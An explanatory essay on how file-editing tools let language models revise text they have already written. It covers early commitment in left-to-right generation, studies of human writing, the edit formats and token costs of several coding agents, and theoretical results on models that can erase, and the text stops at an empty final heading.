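# How file-editing tools let language models revise earlier text, and what they leave unsolved

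## Why does writing from front to back force early decisions, and how do people avoid it?

A language model produces text piece by piece, from the first word to the last. People seldom write anything long that way. They draft the middle before the beginning, go back to cut paragraphs, and change the title at the end. File-editing tools let a model work somewhat more like this, because it can reopen a document it has written and change part of it.

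Coding assistants and some writing assistants depend on file-editing tools. Such an assistant is an agent, a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and continuing. The program around the model, called its harness, offers the tools, carries out the calls and returns the results. A trajectory is the record of a whole run, including the calls, their results and the states of the files along the way. How much an agent gains from going back to a file depends on what is wrong with writing from front to back. A model writing in that order can in principle produce any text, but it has to make its first choices when little of the text exists.

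### One token after another

The unit of text for a language model is the token, a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard description: at each step the model reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or simply the likeliest, and adds it to the end. The model reads the longer sequence and the step repeats. Everything the model can see when it makes a choice is its context, which from the second step on includes its own earlier output. A model that works this way is autoregressive. The probability it gives to a text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

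$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}),$$

that is, the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

This product can represent any distribution over texts. The definitions that Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, use make the proof short. Take any distribution $p$ over finite texts, and let every text finish with a special end marker that counts as its last token. Write $Z(s)$ for the total probability of all texts that begin with the string $s$. Now define the chance of a token $v$ after $s$ as $Z(sv)/Z(s)$, the share of the texts beginning with $s$ that go on with $v$. Multiplying these shares along a text gives

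$$\frac{Z(x_1)}{1}\cdot\frac{Z(x_1x_2)}{Z(x_1)}\cdots\frac{Z(x_1 \dots x_T)}{Z(x_1 \dots x_{T-1})} = Z(x_1 \dots x_T) = p(x).$$

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, and because $x$ includes its end marker, the only text that begins with all of $x$ is $x$ itself. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) points out that the result holds however the texts were written, so it applies even to a book whose last chapter was written first.

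Suppose that every program has two parts, a line that loads a library and a body that uses it, and that 70% of programs read JSON files and 30% read CSV files, always with the matching library. The first factor, the correct probability for an opening line that loads the JSON library, is then 0.7, summed over all the bodies that could follow. After that line, a JSON body has probability 1. A model with these exact probabilities would never write a mismatched program, but its first line would settle what the program does before any of the body exists.

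Nobody can compute the sum for real texts. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the chance that a text of a certain length ends in the word "love". Under an autoregressive model, that means adding up the probabilities of all the texts with that ending, and the number of such texts grows like the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, that number has about 4,700 digits. The exact probability of an opening line is similarly hard to compute, because it is a total over every possible continuation. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a language model instead estimates the total directly from the tokens so far, without doing the addition. Even when a simple rule scores the finished text, these totals are generally complicated functions of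 everything written so far, and they change if the order of writing changes.

Lin and colleagues proved that for some distributions the estimate must fail. In these cases a finished text is quick to score, but the probability of the next token is NP-hard to compute or even to approximate, which means that no fast general method is known. Their proof rests on logical satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. If a text states a formula and then lists values that satisfy it, anyone can check the finished list quickly. But writing the first value requires knowing which first values still lead to a solution, and that can be as hard as finding the solution. Under a common assumption of complexity theory, no amount of training data removes this obstacle, and the number of parameters in the model would have to grow faster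 than any polynomial in the length of the text.

*Lookahead Attention* dismisses such distributions as artificial. Lin and colleagues think they are abundant in language, and give logical inference and choosing words for a given meaning as examples. Neither has counted how often such problems arise in ordinary essays or programs, but a weaker point is enough here and seems hard to dispute. Lin and colleagues note that most of these networks do a bounded or slowly growing amount of computation per token. A token in the first line of a program therefore gets no more computation than a closing bracket near the end, although far more depends on it.

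### Early commitment

Early commitment means having to decide an early part of a text before writing the later parts it depends on. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists it among the drawbacks of left-to-right generation, in which the model has to make decisions in sequence and can hardly revisit a token after producing it.

Many programs begin with a list of imports, the outside libraries the code will use. A writer working from front to back must therefore choose the libraries before writing the code that uses them. A function at line 80 might need date arithmetic, for example, when the list at line 3 has no library for dates. An essay's introduction poses the same problem. It states a thesis and outlines the argument, but by the sixth paragraph the argument may support only a weaker thesis.

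A writer who has only one pass and finds the opening wrong can work around it. A programmer who didn't import a date library at the top can write the date arithmetic by hand, or import the library in the middle of the file, which Python allows and Go does not. An essayist can bend the argument to fit the promised thesis. The writer can also contradict the opening, so that the program crashes when it calls a library it never loaded, or the essay ends by denying its first claim. Or the writer can correct the mistake further down. "The claim I made at the start was too strong" is fine in conversation, but it is a flaw in a finished essay, and a similar admission in a program wouldn't help it compile. In *Reviser*, a paper on a model that writes by moving a cursor, Diab (2026) states that once a one-pass model has produced a token, "a mistake can only be followed by more text".

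A wrong opening also stays in the context, where it influences every later choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a difference between training and use that makes this a problem. In training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true tokens before it, whereas in use it predicts from tokens it has produced itself, which may be poor. If an essay starts with a badly guessed thesis, the model takes that thesis as given, and a model that has learned to continue texts consistently will tend to produce text that supports it.

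Training texts create a further mismatch because they are mostly finished texts, which don't show the order in which they were written. The introduction of a published article comes first on the page, but its author may have rewritten it last, with the whole argument in view. A model trained on the article learns to produce at the start what the author arrived at near the end. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* defends left-to-right order as a natural choice for language models because people write and read in that order. This is broadly true of reading, but the evidence suggests otherwise for writing.

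### How people compose

Linda Flower and John Hayes gave the classic account of how people write in "A cognitive process theory of writing" (1981), after asking writers to think aloud as they worked. In their theory, writing consists of planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing, and any of these can interrupt or take place inside any other. Pat Thomson's blog post *the process of writing* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that planning happens in mid-sentence and revision can happen before a word is on the page. Thomson finds the observations still apt. Hayes agreed on the main points in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), and counted the importance of the text produced so far among the original model's lasting features. A language model shares that feature, since it also chooses each word in view of the text so far, but the writers Flower and Hayes described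 could also change that text.

Thinking aloud shows what writers can put into words about their work, while keystroke logs record the time and place of each insertion, deletion and cursor movement. The logs show revision only when it produces a recorded action. In *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) analysed the logs of 4,992 argumentative essays in English and warned that a writer may review a passage without changing it, and that a pause may accompany several different activities.

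Most logging studies cover short tasks, but Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCHOLAWRITE*, followed real papers for months. They recruited ten computer science graduate students at an American university and used a browser extension to record their changes in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. From November 2023 to February 2024, the extension collected 61,504 writing actions on five papers, all of which became public preprints. Two of the researchers labelled the actions by intention, using 15 categories in three groups: planning, implementation (mainly new text, figures and citations) and revision. Their agreement score on a sample of a thousand actions was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

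The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, though a passage cut and pasted elsewhere probably counts in both totals. On average, planning took 8.0% of the writing time, implementation 54.3% and revision 37.5%. The revision figure understates how much the students went back to earlier text, because it includes only later changes that preserve the meaning. Later changes that alter the meaning, such as weakening the thesis in the introduction, count as implementation, and repairs to a sentence still in progress count as production of text.

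The activities alternated all the time. In 57% of working sessions a writer pursued three or more different intentions. After a spell of work on clarity, the likeliest next step was to produce new text (35% of cases), and the most common sequences of six steps went back and forth between the two. Le and colleagues also compared the first third of each project with the last third, counting the unbroken spells that writers spent on a single intention:

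| Intention | Spells in the first third | Spells in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 23 | 11 |
| Planning sections | 13 | 17 |
| Producing text | 221 | 227 |
| Improving clarity | 43 | 99 |
| Moving text and objects | 8 | 29 |

The authors kept producing new text at a steady rate to the end, while their work on clarity more than doubled and they moved material more than three times as often. If they had drafted first and revised afterwards, they would have produced less new text towards the end. They were even laying out sections late in the process, as they reorganised their papers for submission months after they began writing.

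This evidence is narrow. All ten writers were early in their careers and worked in the same field, and a single paper with several authors supplied 44% of the actions. The logs don't include outlines made on paper or in another program, so planning probably took more time than was recorded. The labels identify the type of each activity but not its place in the text, so we can tell that writers kept switching between drafting and revising, but not how often they jumped from the conclusion back to the first page.

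For early commitment, the distance of a revision matters more than its frequency. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, built a text editor that sorts keystrokes into the processes of Flower and Hayes. A long pause before a burst of typing counts as planning, quick typing as translating, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. Reviewing then divides into local revision, close to the point where the writer is currently adding text, and global revision, at distant places. (The rule also files changes to punctuation under global revision, which makes it a rough measure of distance.)

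One writer in their study recognised local revision on a graph of the keystrokes. The writer had been trying out words and testing ways to start the next sentence, a habit that writing teachers had discouraged. Many deletions are similarly small. In the essays that Mikhaylovskiy studied, only about 4% of the runs of deletion that removed any words removed six or more, though a short deletion can fall anywhere in a text.

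Writers describe global revision less often, but it is more relevant here. Fourteen creative writers wrote short stories in an early version of the editor, then looked at a map of where they had made changes. One saw a cluster of changes at the beginning, where they had put in a lot of information and later taken much of it out. Zhou and colleagues interpret such clusters as a sign that people alternate between drafting later sections and revising earlier ones. This is one person's account of one story, but it describes a revision that a single pass rules out, because the writer changed the opening after seeing from the later text what it should have been.

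### Ways round the problem without an edit tool

A model can get some of this benefit without changing a finished line. It can write an outline first, but the outline is also written front to back, and it can't include what the model would discover only by writing the text. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* builds a limited kind of planning into the network, which uses sampled guesses at the continuation to choose the next token. A second method, drafting in hidden reasoning text, goes further. The model writes a trial version, finds out which libraries the code needs, and then writes the real file from the top with the draft in its context. According to theoretical work summarised in *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), an autoregressive model can compute more when it has enough intermediate steps. Lin and colleagues found that autoregressive models with hidden variables, a description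 that fits unseen drafts, are not subject to the limits they had proved. But drafting means the model writes much of the text twice, and anything it discovers during the final copy still comes too late to change earlier lines. The third method, which Bavarian and colleagues developed for large language models in 2022, trains a model to fill a gap. It cuts a training document into a beginning, a middle and an end, and puts the middle last, so that an ordinary left-to-right model learns to write it with both sides in its context. Such a model can write an import list after the code beneath it. But somebody has to specify where the gap is, so if an introduction has the wrong thesis, somebody has to remove the thesis before the model can fill in a new one.

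## How does an edit tool let a model change what it has already written?

An edit tool lets the model itself identify the passage to change and write its replacement. The model still only adds tokens to the end of its context, but some of those tokens now form an instruction to the harness, which can change any part of a file.

### One edit, step by step

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, follows a single edit from start to finish. A user reports a syntax error in a file called `primes.py` and asks for help. The model hasn't seen the file, so it begins with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives a command and a path:

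```
{"command": "view", "path": "primes.py"}
```

The model then stops. The harness reads the file from the disk, numbers each line and adds the result to the conversation. The model's context now includes the whole script, in which line 19 lacks a colon. The model makes a second call with the command `str_replace`, giving line 19 as the old text and the same line with a colon at the end as the new text.

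The harness searches the file for the old text and counts the matches. If there is exactly one, it replaces it with the new text, saves the file and reports success. If there are none or several, it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error. Anthropic's sample error for several matches includes their number and a request for more of the surrounding text. The model then continues with the result in its context, and can correct a failed call, make another edit, or tell the user that the work is finished.

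The line numbers in the view are not part of the file, so the model has to leave them out when it quotes a line. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for its coding models, includes this instruction in its recommended prompt. When the tool reports success, that means only that the text changed. Anthropic advises developers to run tests or a syntax check after each edit to find out whether the change was right.

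After the edit, the file contains only the new version of line 19, but the context contains both versions because the loop adds the new line without deleting the old view. To know the file's current contents, the model has to combine the old view with the record of its edits, or view the file again.

### Four ways to describe a change

Suppose that a model is writing a Python script of 400 lines, or about 4,000 tokens, that adds up a shop's orders. It begins like this:

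```
# Prints total sales for each customer.

import csv

ORDERS = "orders.csv"
REPORT = "report.txt"
```

Near line 380, the script turns out to need its totals split by month, which requires Python's `date` type. It now needs a second import, and its header comment is out of date. If the model is writing the whole script in one call, it can't stop to fix line 3, because the harness saves the file only when the call is complete. It has to finish the script first, then go back and fix the opening.

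The first format is string replacement, the one in the `primes.py` example. The call contains the exact old text and the text that takes its place. Two calls repair the script, one for the import and one for the comment:

```
{"command": "str_replace", "path": "sales.py",
 "old_str": "import csv",
 "new_str": "import csv\nfrom datetime import date"}

{"command": "str_replace", "path": "sales.py",
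 "old_str": "# Prints total sales for each customer.",
 "new_str": "# Prints total sales for each customer and month."}
```

The `\n` stands for a line break. The first call adds a line by replacing an existing line with itself plus the new one. The tool uses the old text both to find the place to edit and to identify what to remove, so the old text has to be long enough to occur only once. If `import csv` also appeared in a comment further down, the call would fail unless the model also quoted a neighbouring line.

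Insertion at a line uses a number as the address instead. In Anthropic's tool, the number is that of the line after which the new text goes, and 0 means the top of the file:

```
{"command": "insert", "path": "sales.py",
 "insert_line": 3,
 "insert_text": "from datetime import date\n"}
```

Inserting by line number is shorter than replacing text, since the model doesn't have to quote anything, but it can't remove text, so the header comment still needs a replacement. The harness also has no old text to check, so it will insert the line even if the line number is wrong. Each insertion moves every later line down, so a model that makes several insertions from one view of the file has to adjust its line numbers or work from the bottom up.

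A patch gives the lines to remove and the lines to add, with some unchanged lines to show where. OpenAI's version has the name V4A, and a V4A patch can make both repairs at once:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: sales.py
@@
-# Prints total sales for each customer.
+# Prints total sales for each customer and month.
 
 import csv
+from datetime import date
 
 ORDERS = "orders.csv"
 REPORT = "report.txt"
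*** End Patch
```

In a V4A patch, a minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign a line to add, and a space a line that stays. OpenAI's guide to its GPT-4.1 model specifies three unchanged lines above and below each change by default. If those lines appear in more than one place, the patch can name the class or function after the `@@` sign. The patches that programmers exchange usually give line numbers there, but V4A uses the surrounding lines instead. Each group of changes works as a string replacement. The old text is all the lines with a minus sign or a space, and the new text is all those with a plus sign or a space. A patch contains each unchanged line only once, whereas a string replacement has to repeat in the new text any unchanged line it uses to locate the change.

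The format has a formal grammar, which a developer can pass to OpenAI's interface along with the tool. According to the *Codex Prompting Guide*, a patch consists of an opening line, one or more file sections and a closing line, and each section adds, deletes or updates a file. An update can also rename the file. The grammar covers only the form of a patch, so a grammatical patch can still include an instruction to remove a line that the file doesn't contain.

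The last format is the whole-file rewrite, in which the model writes the complete file again and the harness overwrites the old one:

```
{"path": "sales.py",
 "content": "# Prints total sales for each customer and month.\n\nimport csv\nfrom datetime import date\n ..."}
```

The dots stand for about 395 lines that the model has to reproduce exactly. When the model rewrites the whole file, it doesn't have to specify where the change goes, so the edit can't fail for lack of a matching string. But the model may accidentally change any of the lines it meant to keep.

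### What the example costs

Output tokens take time and money, and the formats differ widely in how many they need. The following illustrative figures assume four bytes per token, a rule of thumb from the *Codex Prompting Guide*, plus 20 tokens per call for the tool's name and the markup around it.

| Method | Calls | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two string replacements | 2 | 112 |
| One insertion and one string replacement | 2 | 107 |
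| One patch | 1 | 80 |
| Whole-file rewrite | 1 | 4,040 |

The two replacements use less than 3% of the tokens needed for the rewrite. They average 56 tokens each, so the model could make 72 such edits before rewriting the file would take fewer tokens. The limit is lower for patches with scattered changes. A one-line change with three unchanged lines on each side takes eight lines, or about 80 tokens at this script's ten tokens per line, so the patch becomes longer than the rewrite at around 50 changes.

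Larger edits lower the limit much faster. In this example, a string replacement takes about 40 tokens for the wrapping, plus the old and new text. Replacing a ten-line block with another of the same length therefore takes about 240 tokens, and 17 such edits use more tokens than the rewrite, although they change only 170 of the 400 lines. However the model divides the work, string replacement uses more tokens than a rewrite once it replaces about half of the file with new text of similar length, because the calls contain both the old and new versions of every replaced line. Deletion also requires the old text, so to cut a 1,000-token function, the model has to write out all 1,000 tokens.

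This count leaves out the model's hidden reasoning and everything it reads. Viewing the script adds 4,000 input tokens, and the definition of Anthropic's editing tool adds 700 more. Separate calls can also mean separate requests, each of which needs the conversation so far in the model's context. OpenAI's advice therefore has to balance the size of edits against the number of calls. *Apply Patch*, the manual for its patch tool, recommends small, focused changes over huge rewrites, while the prompt in the *Codex Prompting Guide* tells the model to group related edits instead of making many tiny patches.

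The format that needs the least output doesn't always work best. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the programmer Can Bölük (_can1357) quotes a finding by Cursor, the maker of a code editor, that rewriting the full file worked better than patch-like edits for files of under 400 lines. The example script is right at that limit.

### What eleven coding agents use

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents as it stood in July 2026. They had to work from a circulated copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The study describes how the agents work without testing which works best. This table gives the means that it lists for changing an existing file:

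| Agent | Formats | How the old text must match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | String replacement | Exactly, in one place |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Patch | By the lines in the patch |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | String replacement, whole-file rewrite | Exactly if possible, then more loosely |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral) | String replacement | Exactly, in one place |
| OpenHands | String replacement, patch, and an edit tool adapted from Gemini's | Exactly, in one place |
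| Aider | 13 modes, including replacement, patch and rewrite | Exactly if possible, then more loosely |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | String replacement, patch, whole-file rewrite | Exactly if possible, then more loosely |
| Pi | Several string replacements in one call | Exactly, apart from some spacing and character variants |
| OpenCode | Patch for GPT models, string replacement for others | Exactly if possible, then more loosely |
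| Mini-SWE-Agent | Shell commands | By a pattern that the model writes |
| OpenClaw | None listed | Not applicable |

Barbaste and colleagues leave OpenClaw out of this comparison because they don't count it as a code editor. Of the other ten, eight offer string replacement and five offer a patch. Claude Code can also overwrite a whole file, but Anthropic says the model uses string replacement when only part of a file has to change. Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is about 100 lines long, has no edit tool. Its model changes files with ordinary commands such as `sed`, which can delete lines 120 to 219 by number without quoting them.

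Edit formats vary partly because companies train their models on particular ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 extensively on V4A, and recommends that developers use its exact version of the patch tool with the Codex models. Anthropic built the layout of its text editor's calls into the Claude models, and developers can't change it. An agent that works with models from several companies therefore has a reason to offer more than one format. OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool instead of the string-replacement and file-writing tools. Aider also chooses a format to suit the model.

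The agents also differ on whether a model has to read a file before changing it. In Claude Code, this depends on the model, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must have read the file in the same conversation, and a view that the harness cut short doesn't count. Newer models can edit a file they haven't read if the reading tool is available and reading the file wouldn't require the user's permission. For every model, the old text must match the file character for character, and it must occur only once unless the call sets an option to replace every occurrence.

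A person or another program may change the file after the model has read it. Claude Code still accepts the edit if the old text matches exactly one place in the current file and the harness can read the file without asking the user. The tool's result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the model rereads it before any edit that depends on the surrounding text. This seems sensible, because an exact match is good evidence that the passage is still there, but not that the rest of the file is unchanged. For instance, someone could have deleted the function that used `date`, and the edit would still add the new import without an error.

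In other agents, the rule may exist only as an instruction to the model. Mistral Vibe's prompt tells the model never to edit a file it hasn't read in the session and, after first reading a file, to wait until the next turn to edit it. OpenCode tells the model that its edit tool returns an error if the model hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks reading. OpenDev, an agent outside their study, has both an instruction and a check. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists reading before editing among the rules in OpenDev's prompt, and the detection of outdated reads among the checks in its tools. OpenDev also logs its changes to files so that it can reverse them.

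### When several changes belong together

The script needs both repairs, but each string-replacement call succeeds or fails separately. If the first call works and the second doesn't, the script will run, but its header will describe it incorrectly. The error appears in the model's context, so the model can try again, but the file stays only partly repaired until the second edit succeeds.

A patch can combine the changes, but its format doesn't determine what happens when only some of them fit. In *Apply Patch*, OpenAI lets the developer who writes the harness choose whether to undo everything if one part fails or keep the parts that worked. OpenAI's example program, in which the model renames a function used in two files, keeps the parts that worked. It receives a separate operation for each file, applies them in turn and reports each as completed or failed. By contrast, *Chapter 6* of an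 unofficial guide describes a patch in Codex, OpenAI's own agent, as all or nothing even across several files. It describes edits in Claude Code as independent of one another.

Two of the agents in the table deal with the problem inside the tool. Hermes checks that its changes can be made before it applies them. Pi accepts a list of replacements in a single call and refuses the list if any two overlap, since the first replacement could remove the text that the second is meant to match. With either design, the model could send the import and the comment together.

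### The same operations on prose

None of these formats requires the file to be a program. Anthropic describes its tool as suitable for code or other text documents, and one of OpenAI's examples has the model write a shopping list. In *Anthropic API*, a note from March 2025, Simon Willison observed that Anthropic had already been using the same method in Claude Artifacts, which shows a document or small program beside the chat.

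Suppose that a model has written a report on a city's night bus. The introduction promises that the service pays for itself, but the figures in the sixth section show that fares cover only two thirds of the cost. The model can repair the claim with one replacement:

```
{"command": "str_replace", "path": "report.md",
 "old_str": "the night bus pays for itself",
 "new_str": "fares cover two thirds of the night bus's costs"}
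```

If the whole opening paragraph has to change, the model can quote all of it as the old text and write a new one. To put a new paragraph in front of the old one, it can insert the text after the title:

```
{"command": "insert", "path": "report.md",
 "insert_line": 2,
 "insert_text": "Fares cover two thirds of what the night bus costs to run. The city pays the rest.\n\n"}
```

Here line 1 is the title and line 2 is blank. The model writes this paragraph with the figures from the sixth section in its context, which were not available when it wrote the first version.

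Editing prose with a patch can take many tokens, because a patch works on whole lines, and in many text files a paragraph is a single long line. Suppose an essay has 4,000 tokens, in paragraphs of about 200 tokens separated by blank lines. To change one word, a patch has to remove the whole paragraph and add it again, which takes 400 tokens. The three unchanged lines on each side include one neighbouring paragraph, which adds another 400 tokens in total. Five such changes in separate places would take as many tokens as writing the essay again. A model can halve this by leaving out the unchanged lines, which V4A's grammar doesn't require. String replacement avoids the problem because its old text can begin and end in the middle of a line.

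Moving a paragraph is awkward in all four formats. The graduate students whose writing Le and colleagues logged moved material far more often towards the end of their projects. A person can do this by cutting and pasting, but none of the formats has an equivalent. V4A's "move" command only renames files. With string replacement, a model has to write the paragraph twice, once as the old text to delete and once as new text in its new place. Moving a 200-token paragraph therefore takes 400 tokens, and the second copy may differ from the first because the model has to write it again.

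## What does editing change if every edit is still written left to right?

An edit overwrites part of the file but only adds to the context, so old versions of the text pile up in the context over a long run. Suppose the model changes the header comment of the sales script five times. The file has one header comment, but the context has six versions of it. Five are out of date, and the model has written each of those twice, once when it was new and once as the text to be replaced in the next edit. The model can tell which version is current only from their order.

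Editing therefore removes a mistake from the document but not from the model's context, where it can still influence what the model writes next. When the model writes the conclusion, for example, its context contains both an abandoned thesis and the edit that replaced it. *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* (2026) calls editing in autoregressive models indirect because the model cannot change its earlier decisions in place.

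### Smaller commitments

The model also writes each edit from front to back. In a string replacement, it writes the old text before the new, so it has to choose which passage to replace before it starts the replacement. It can't then widen that passage if it finds that more of the surrounding text needs to change. If it is replacing a whole introduction, it has to write the first sentence before the last.

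Editing reduces early commitment from the whole document to a single edit. When the model first wrote the header of the sales script, it had yet to write nearly all of the 4,000 tokens that the header describes. When it replaces the header, it writes about ten tokens with the finished script in its context. If the new line is also wrong, the model can replace it with another short edit. Rewriting the whole file extends the commitment to the whole document again, but the model now has a complete draft to work from.

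Going back to a file lets a writer choose the order of writing and change what is already there. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out what each ability adds on its own. They compared autoregressive models with masked diffusion models, which can fill in a text in any order.

### Writing in any order

A masked diffusion model starts with the user's prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, called masks. At each step, the network uses the whole sequence, both before and after each blank, to predict a token for every blank. The software keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the other blanks for later steps, until none remain. To train such a model, developers blank out a random share of the tokens in existing texts and have the network predict them.

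A standard masked diffusion model could write the line of the sales script that uses `date` before it writes the import. But it would need to have left the right number of blanks for it at the top, and it couldn't correct the import afterwards, because it doesn't revise a token once it has filled the position (*LED*, 2026).

Yang and colleagues proved that being able to write tokens in any order adds little by itself. A left-to-right model can get the same effect by writing each token's position before the token, for example "380, `date`" and then "3, `import`". The network can look up any earlier pair, so it can put the text in order internally.

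Theorem 3 of Yang and colleagues applies to any masked diffusion model that fills one blank per step in a context of length $S$. Each such model has a left-to-right counterpart, with a fixed number of extra layers, that makes the same choices in the same sequence. If the input has $n$ tokens, the counterpart needs a context of length $2S - n - 1$, slightly less than double $S$. They gave the left-to-right model the same two-way network and the same padding of blanks, so that order was the only difference. They also assumed that the network can compute the rule for choosing the next position.

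An insertion call is much like one of these pairs, because it gives a line number and then the text. In terms of writing order alone, an edit tool already gives a language model most of the flexibility of a masked diffusion model.

### Overwriting and memory

Editing lets a model overwrite earlier text and so reuse the same space. Someone solving a sudoku in pencil can erase each failed guess and keep using one grid. If they couldn't erase, they would have to draw a new grid after each failed guess, and the paper they used would grow with the amount of work.

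In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. PSPACE is the class that an algorithm can solve with a polynomially bounded amount of memory, in any number of steps. PSPACE contains all of P, along with many problems that have no known fast method, including sudoku generalised to grids of any size. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though this would follow from a proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about that autumn's run of AI proofs, expects a proof that P ≠ NP before long.

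Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues limits models that can't erase. In their notation,

$$\mathsf{MDM}(S(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{PRAM}(1, \tilde{O}(S(n)^3)),$$

which means that a single processor can solve, in about $S^3$ steps, any problem that a masked diffusion model can solve with a context of length $S$. The proof is a count. At each step the network compares every position with every other, which takes about $S^2$ operations. Each step also fills at least one blank for good, so there are at most $S$ steps. If $S$ is polynomial in $n$, then so is $S^3$, and the model can't solve anything outside P. Autoregressive models have a similar limit, since they can't erase either.

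Yang and colleagues then let the diffusion model turn a written token back into a blank, insert a blank, or delete a blank. They call this any-process generation. If a parallel program runs for time $T$ and uses $S$ units of memory, an any-process model can carry it out in a number of steps proportional to $T$, with a context proportional to $S$ (Theorem 4). Without erasing, their construction needs a context proportional to the program's total work, because every value it stores remains there. With a polynomial context, an any-process model can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

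Editing saves space but may take more time. A context of $S$ positions, each holding one of $k$ possible tokens, can pass through as many as $k^S$ different states before repeating one, so the length of a run can be exponential in $S$.

Some working models can also overwrite tokens they have already written. One is LLaDA2.1-mini, a masked diffusion model with 16 billion parameters used in the experiments in *Targeted Remasking* (2026). *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) distinguishes remasking, which blanks a token so that the model can fill it again, from revision, which replaces the token directly. It describes both as substantial gains in power.

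### What erasing did for sudoku

Yang and colleagues tested their operations on sudoku, where a solver may have to guess and backtrack. Their model stored a puzzle as a sequence of 324 tokens, which stayed the same length throughout. Each cell had a value, a colour to show which guess it depended on, and a marker for guesses and dead ends. When a guess led to a contradiction, the model marked the place, blanked the cells that depended on the guess and tried another value.

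| Model | Training puzzles | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no solving order given | 1.8 million | 42 million | 9.73% |
| Autoregressive, solving order given | 1.8 million | 42 million | 87.18% |
| Masked diffusion, basic version | 1.8 million | 6 million | 6.88% |
| Masked diffusion, best rule for choosing cells | 1.8 million | 6 million | 89.49% |
| Any-process | 100 | 1.2 million | 99.28% |

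The contrast is smaller than the figure of 100 puzzles suggests. Each puzzle supplied about 25,000 training examples, one for each step of a backtracking solver, so the model learned from about 2.5 million steps that showed it how to search. The other models' scores come from an earlier study, and those models did not receive the same training. The experiment shows that a tiny model can learn to search by erasing, but it can't separate the benefit of erasing from the benefit of better training.

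Theorem 3 concerns what a model could compute with ideal parameters, but the table shows that a good order can matter a great deal in training. It raised both of the older kinds of model from under 10% to nearly 90%.

A smaller test shows why editing can make a task easier to learn. Models had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. From four training examples, an any-process model with about 200 parameters learned to delete 0s and pairs of 1s until at most one 1 was left, and it was right on strings of any length. Autoregressive models that wrote out a running total were trained on up to 10,000 examples and still failed on strings longer than those they had trained on.

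### Keeping track of a list of edits

If a left-to-right model can imitate free order by writing positions, it could try to imitate editing by writing the operation too. Each entry would then contain an operation, a position and a token, which is close to what an agent writes when it sends edit calls. Theorem 6 suggests that this imitation can fail, because the model has to work out what the text looks like after all the edits so far.

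Suppose a text consists of the letters a, b, c, d. Deleting position 2 leaves a, c, d. Inserting x at the front gives x, a, c, d, and deleting position 3 then leaves x, a, d. Working out that the third letter is now d requires tracking how each edit shifted the positions. This is easy with three edits, but after thousands, which letter is at each position depends on a long chain of earlier insertions and deletions.

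The theorem concerns models of constant depth, whose number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. Ordinary language models have constant depth, which limits how many computations they can do in sequence before the next token. According to the theorem, there is an any-process model of constant depth that no autoregressive model of constant depth can imitate on every input by writing such a list. Each such autoregressive model will, on some input, write edits that are invalid or lead to a different text.

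The proof depends on two unproven assumptions. Yang and colleagues reduce the task to a problem called PRESERVES, that of determining whether an item survives a list of insertions and deletions and ends up at a given position. They conjecture that PRESERVES is at least as hard as everything in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proof also requires TC⁰, the class to which constant-depth networks belong, to be smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe.

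Yang and colleagues also tested models on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by one-way edges. The task was to cut all routes from one node to another by removing as few edges as possible. They trained an any-process model and an autoregressive model of the same size on the steps of a standard algorithm for 100,000 graphs. The any-process model changed the graph itself, while the autoregressive model read the starting graph, wrote every change as a position, an operation and a value, and then wrote the final graph.

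| Nodes | Autoregressive accuracy | Any-process accuracy | Average autoregressive sequence | Average any-process sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.32% | 100% | 932 tokens | 56 tokens |
| 5 | 43.04% | 100% | 1,375 tokens | 81 tokens |
| 6 | 0.30% | 100% | 2,083 tokens | 114 tokens |
| 10 | Not reported | 99.92% | 4,915 tokens | 270 tokens |

The collapse between four and six nodes fits the theorem, but sequence length may be a simpler explanation. The autoregressive sequences were about 17 times as long, and a small model may fail on long sequences for many reasons. Yang and colleagues didn't include an autoregressive model that saw the current graph after every step, which would have been a useful control.

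### Rereading the file

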